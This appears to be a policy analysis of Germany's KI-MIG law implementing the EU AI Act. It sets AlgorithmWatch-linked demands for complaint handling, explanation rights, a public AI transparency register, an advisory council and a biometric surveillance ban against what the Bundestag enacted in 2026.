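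Suppose the police in one Land stop someone because facial recognition software has wrongly matched the person with a suspect. The person complains to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency passes the complaint to the supervisor the Land has chosen, or to a contact point it has named, and must tell the person where the complaint has gone. If the complaint also concerns data protection or discrimination, the agency forwards it to the body responsible for protecting that right. As worded, § 8(2) requires the agency to inform the person only about the transfer to the AI supervisor.

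If the person complains to the wrong AI supervisor, that authority sends the complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur. The right supervisor keeps the case and sends the agency a copy. The Bundesnetzagentur can thus build a national overview of complaints, even though it does not decide many of them.

Sombetzki wanted the agency to remain the person's contact throughout any complaint procedure that started there. The model was § 20 of the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, which, as Sombetzki described it, keeps the coordinating office for online platforms as the complainant's contact throughout. The KI-MIG does not adopt this model, so after the transfer the person in the example has to follow up with an authority they did not choose and may never have heard of.

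As a single contact, the Bundesnetzagentur could have passed on questions and reported progress while the Land authority investigated, without deciding cases for the Länder. The constitutional objection to federal supervision of Länder bodies is therefore weaker against this proposal. The extra correspondence would still have needed staff.

Sombetzki had more success with the wording on access to the complaints system. The ministry draft had called for a system that was "easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly". The government bill replaced these words with a reference to the federal ordinance on accessible information technology. This kept the technical standard for people with disabilities but dropped the broader aim of making complaints easy for everyone. Sombetzki asked lawmakers to restore the words, and the coalition groups did so in June.

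The new § 8(3) also requires the system to let affected people submit "sufficiently precise and adequately reasoned" complaints. Read literally, this requires the agency to make such complaints possible, which it could do with clear questions and examples on an online form. But officials might also treat it as a standard that each complaint must meet, which would be a problem for people who see only the result of a decision and know little about the software behind it. The Bundestag committee's explanation supports the more generous reading, since it describes the aim as low-threshold and effective access for consumers. The committee also wants forwarding to be user-friendly.

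The law sets no deadline for handling complaints and does not require regular updates. The Greens' rejected motion would have required both, along with published analyses of patterns in the complaints.

Sombetzki also asked lawmakers to name the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency in § 9(4), which lists other authorities that AI supervisors must involve when a case concerns their field. The enacted list includes the data protection authorities and the Federal Cartel Office, but not the Anti-Discrimination Agency. The agency can still receive complaints under § 8 if it is responsible for protecting the right in question.

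### The right to an explanation

People can write a complaint more easily if they know how AI affected a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer, such as an employer who rejects an applicant, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

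Sombetzki thought individuals were extremely unlikely to use this right effectively without practical help. People can rarely tell when a decision about them is based on AI, so they may not know there is anything to ask about. Sombetzki wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to help make explanations possible, offer advice and information, and support this with public campaigns.

Under § 12 of the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur advises companies and public bodies, but the law creates no comparable service for people affected by AI decisions. The digital committee clarified that market surveillance authorities supervise compliance with Article 86. A job applicant can therefore turn to the Bundesnetzagentur if an employer refuses to explain a decision, but must first know about the right to an explanation and suspect that the employer used AI.

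§ 15(2), as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, sets a fine of up to €50,000 for deployers that do not ensure that a person receives the explanation they have a right to. The fine applies to high-risk systems in biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services, such as credit, but not to those in law enforcement, migration or justice.

§ 17(2) exempts public bodies from fines, which further narrows who can be fined. A private university can be fined for refusing to explain an AI-based admissions decision, but a state university cannot. The right to an explanation applies to both, and a supervisor can intervene in either case. But the fine mainly affects private companies, whereas Sombetzki had asked for trust-building measures above all where the state uses AI.

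## What did Sombetzki ask for on public registers, civil society and biometric surveillance?

Sombetzki wanted an AI transparency register, a compulsory public list of the AI systems that public bodies use, because people often do not know when an authority uses AI. Both statements also called for an advisory council, a clearer role for anti-discrimination bodies and a ban on biometric remote identification in public spaces.

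### Why the EU database was not enough

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. Sombetzki objected that it would list only a few of the systems public bodies use, with few data fields for each. An authority's chatbot for general enquiries, for example, is not normally high-risk, so it would not appear.

AlgorithmWatch had already developed an alternative with partners from research and public administration. In *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) pointed out that the EU database also makes exceptions for law enforcement and border control, two of the areas where Sombetzki most wanted independent supervision. They proposed a register of all AI systems in operational use in public administration, without blanket exceptions. It would leave out systems still being tested to keep the list manageable.

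Sombetzki wanted the register entries to give people a basis for questions and complaints. If an employment office used AI to predict how soon someone would find work, for example, the entry would explain what problem the system was meant to solve and what the office hoped to gain, such as lower costs or support for its staff. It would set out the legal and ethical requirements, all effects on fundamental rights and the countermeasures. It would also cover energy use and emissions, and name those responsible for designing and introducing the system.

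This is a lot to ask for every system. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues warned against overloading the register and did not want it to also serve as a tool for checking whether authorities obey the law. Neither of Sombetzki's statements distinguishes between a simple translation tool and software that influences decisions about benefits. A shorter form for the translation tool would save work without losing much.

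### Why entries should be compulsory

Germany already has a voluntary list for the federal administration, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), which the digital ministry now runs. Sombetzki argued that voluntary entries would inevitably leave gaps.

The available numbers give this argument only limited support. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues found 48 productive applications on the marketplace in April 2025. Botta (2025), in *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, put the total number of listed systems at 186 and the number of AI projects and applications in the federal administration at over 200. These figures come from different counts, so they cannot show how many systems are missing.

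Botta's criticism of the content is more convincing. The marketplace offered only short descriptions, some of which repeated the project's title, and did not explain its risk categories. It helped authorities learn from each other but gave the public only a superficial view. It included no systems used by the Länder or municipalities.

The Netherlands shows that more informative register entries are possible. From 2013, a self-learning Dutch algorithm estimated the risk of fraud by families receiving childcare benefits, and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The authorities sent tens of thousands of repayment demands, most of them unjustified. The scandal came to light in late 2019 and led the government to resign.

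The Dutch state responded in late 2022 with a central public register of algorithms. According to Botta, authorities can use it to describe a system's advantages and disadvantages, its legal basis, the data it uses, how staff check its results and what impact assessments they have done. An honest entry could have exposed the use of nationality much earlier. When Botta wrote, the register contained over 900 algorithms but was still voluntary, though there were plans to make it compulsory. It is therefore a good model for the content of entries, but it does not show whether a legal duty would produce a complete list.

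### Who would run the register, and whom could it bind?

Sombetzki considered the Bundesnetzagentur ideal for running the national register because it already coordinates AI supervision. It could then also oversee public bodies' duty to register high-risk systems in the EU database. A technical link between the register and the database would avoid duplicate structures, and the government could close voluntary platforms that were no longer needed.

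Sombetzki doubted that the agency's leaders were independent enough to inspect how the police use AI, but trusted the agency with the register. These positions are compatible if the agency mainly collects and publishes entries, but harder to reconcile if it has to tell a ministry that an entry conceals a risk.

The register was meant to cover the whole public sector eventually, but Sombetzki asked the Bundestag to bind only federal bodies for now. The constitution lets the federation make such rules for Länder authorities only where they carry out federal law. A federal register law could therefore cover a Land office that administers a federal benefit, but not a school that uses AI under Land law.

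Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues wanted to amend the constitution to allow a joint register. They saw an opportunity in the coalition agreement of April 2025, in which the coalition planned to let the federation regulate digital administrative procedures and provide shared IT systems. But they also wanted nationwide powers to supervise and impose sanctions, and it is uncertain whether the coalition's plan would include these. The Länder can also act on their own. A bill published by the Hessischer Landtag (2025) proposed a public register for high-risk applications in Hesse.

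Sombetzki also argued that the register needed a statute, because the Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament to decide essential questions, including those that affect fundamental rights. This is a good reason to prefer a statute to an internal government decision, but it does not show that the constitution requires a register. Sombetzki acknowledged that freedom of information does not oblige the state to publish information.

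### Does EU law permit a national register?

Sombetzki argued that member states may pass such rules as long as the rules do not hinder the free movement of goods and services or obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties. A register that makes public administration more transparent would do neither. Sombetzki added that if EU lawmakers had wanted the EU database to replace the Dutch register, they would have had to say so explicitly.

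Sombetzki relied on Botta's article for the legal analysis, but Botta was not a neutral source. Botta co-wrote the policy paper, and FÖV Speyer's *AI used by the state* describes the article as a central outcome of a project on which the research institute worked with AlgorithmWatch.

The conclusion is nevertheless plausible. The main difficulty is recital 1 of the AI Act, under which member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. But a duty to publish information about a system does not stop an authority from using it, and the duty applies to the state rather than to companies selling AI. The legal risk would grow if authorities could only buy systems whose providers disclosed more than the AI Act requires. The Dutch register adds little to the legal case because it is voluntary and so imposes no duty that could conflict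 with EU law.

### The register that Germany created

In June 2026, the coalition groups added a different register to the KI-MIG. Under § 20, the Bundesnetzagentur keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2), including AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas and water. This implements Article 49(5) of the AI Act, which requires these systems to be registered at national level.

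Providers must register a system before they put it on the market or into service, unless they are public bodies of the Länder. Among deployers, only federal public bodies have to register. If a private electricity company buys an AI system to protect its grid, only the provider has to register it. Supervisors can obtain information about systems they are responsible for, and the Bundesnetzagentur can pass information to the Commission and other bodies under the AI Act when its tasks require this. § 20, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, rules out disclosure to anyone else.

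| Register | Systems covered | Who must make entries? | Who can read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Some high-risk systems | Providers and public bodies that use the systems | The public, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement |
| German marketplace | AI in the federal administration | Nobody | The public |
| Dutch register, as of 2025 | Algorithms in public bodies | Nobody | The public |
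| § 20 of the KI-MIG | High-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Providers and federal bodies that use the systems | Supervisors and certain EU bodies |
| AlgorithmWatch's proposal | All AI in productive use in public administration | Public bodies | The public |

Security may be a good reason to keep details of grid software secret, but not details of an office's chatbot or of most software for processing applications. The § 20 register therefore does not replace the one Sombetzki wanted, but it does show that the federation can require its own bodies to register AI systems with the Bundesnetzagentur.

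### The advisory council

Sombetzki criticised the ministry draft of September 2025 for leaving out civil society, since it dealt only with cooperation between public bodies. The government bill required the coordination centre to ensure "appropriate, transparent and regular" involvement of civil society, trade unions, business, research and the Länder. Sombetzki still found this too vague and wanted a permanent AI advisory council.

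The proposed AI council was modelled on the one created by § 21 of the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, in which representatives from civil society, research and business advise the coordinating office for online platforms. The AI council would advise the Bundesnetzagentur on fundamental questions, recommend ways to apply the AI Act effectively and uniformly, and raise scientific, technical and social issues.

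Sombetzki wanted the council to have enough power to form its own view. Members could question the authorities and see documents such as the exit reports from the regulatory sandbox, which record what happened in a test. The council would adopt its own rules of procedure without a ministry's approval and commission its own studies. It would need a funded office and allowances for its members. Meetings would normally be public and open to contributions from other organisations.

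The council's access to documents could conflict with its public meetings, because sandbox reports may contain business secrets. Sombetzki did not explain how the council would handle confidential material. It could discuss such material in closed sessions, since Sombetzki asked for public meetings only as a general rule.

The Bundestag did not change the bill's general duty in § 5. The coordination centre could set up a civil society council under this duty, but the law does not require one or give its members any rights. In an accompanying resolution, the Bundestag called for continuous, independent and transparent expert support. The digital committee will provide this through talks every six months with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research.

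These talks may help members of parliament notice problems, but the experts will advise a parliamentary committee, while Sombetzki wanted advice to go to the authority that applies the law. The resolution gives the experts no right to see documents, no office and no budget, and a later committee could drop the talks without changing the law. Civil society has a firmer legal role in the second evaluation of the KI-MIG, in which the federal government must consider assessments from consumer groups, social partners and other organisations.

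### Anti-discrimination bodies and Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act gives investigative rights to public bodies that protect fundamental rights. As Sombetzki described the article in March 2026, if the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency suspected that recruitment software disadvantaged older applicants, for example, it could demand the documentation that the AI Act requires, in an accessible language and format, provided it needed the documentation for its work. It could then request technical tests and insist on the market surveillance authority's full cooperation.

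The Weizenbaum-Institut noted that member states had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. According to Sombetzki, Germany's list consisted mainly of data protection authorities, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and an ombuds office in Berlin. Sombetzki wanted to add at least the anti-discrimination bodies of other Länder and the federal agency for protecting children and young people in the media.

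Sombetzki feared that these rights would have little effect without active help from the market surveillance authorities, and therefore asked for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency to be named in § 9(4). The enacted list omits the agency, but this does not exclude it from cooperation, because the list is not exhaustive and § 9(2) separately requires AI supervisors and Article 77 bodies to inform each other about planned measures that affect their responsibilities.

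Because § 9(4) does not name the Anti-Discrimination Agency, the agency has no guaranteed part in the two evaluations of the law. Under § 19(4), the federal government must involve the authorities that § 9(4) names, which include data protection authorities and the Federal Cartel Office.

### Biometric surveillance

Sombetzki wanted Germany to ban biometric remote identification, both live and in later searches of recordings. The term means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in video footage with a database. The AI Act bans the police from doing this in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions, and member states can pass stricter rules for both live and later identification.

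In March 2026, Sombetzki wrote that German law gave the police no legal basis for using either method, but that authorities repeatedly stretched existing powers to justify it. An explicit ban would make this harder, though a future parliament could repeal it by ordinary law.

Sombetzki also criticised drafts from the interior and justice ministries that would let investigators automatically compare biometric data with publicly available material from the internet. Sombetzki argued that parts of these drafts directly contradicted the AI Act's bans. They probably conflict with the ban on untargeted scraping of facial images. Whether a search breaches that ban depends on how the police or their supplier obtain the images for comparison.

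When Sombetzki submitted the evidence, the plans were still ministry drafts that the cabinet had not yet sent to parliament. The KI-MIG does not contain the additional ban. Sombetzki had also wanted it to spell out the existing EU bans, but those apply directly in Germany anyway.

### The hearing and the vote in June

Sombetzki was one of ten experts at the hearing on 23 March 2026. The others included Botta, the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security, the federal data protection commissioner, and representatives of consumers and the AI industry. The digital committee's report does not summarise what Sombetzki said or how members replied, and refers to a video recording for the results. In written evidence, Botta (2026) also listed the missing transparency register and the involvement of research, business and civil society among the bill's gaps.

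Members' clearest written response was the Greens' motion at the committee's final meeting on 10 June. Besides staffing and complaints, its 21 points covered several of Sombetzki's other demands. The Greens called for an independent advisory council with its own office and budget, and for turning the marketplace into a compulsory public register for the federal administration. They also wanted to rule out biometric identification in public places, whether live or afterwards. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against the motion, while the Greens and the Left Party supported it.

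The committee voted on all 21 points together, so the result does not show what each group thought of the register or the council. The report records no specific objection to either. The SPD said that the non-public register met the requirements of the AI Act and that the six-monthly talks would continuously involve civil society and researchers. The SPD's first argument explains why Germany needed § 20, but not why it should have no public register as well. The Greens complained that the coalition had adopted too little of the experts' advice and had not done enough for transparency and fundamental rights.

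AlgorithmWatch still wanted the register after the vote. Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (2026), an entry dated 1 July, lists the register as one of the organisation's goals and gives the constitution as the federal law affected.
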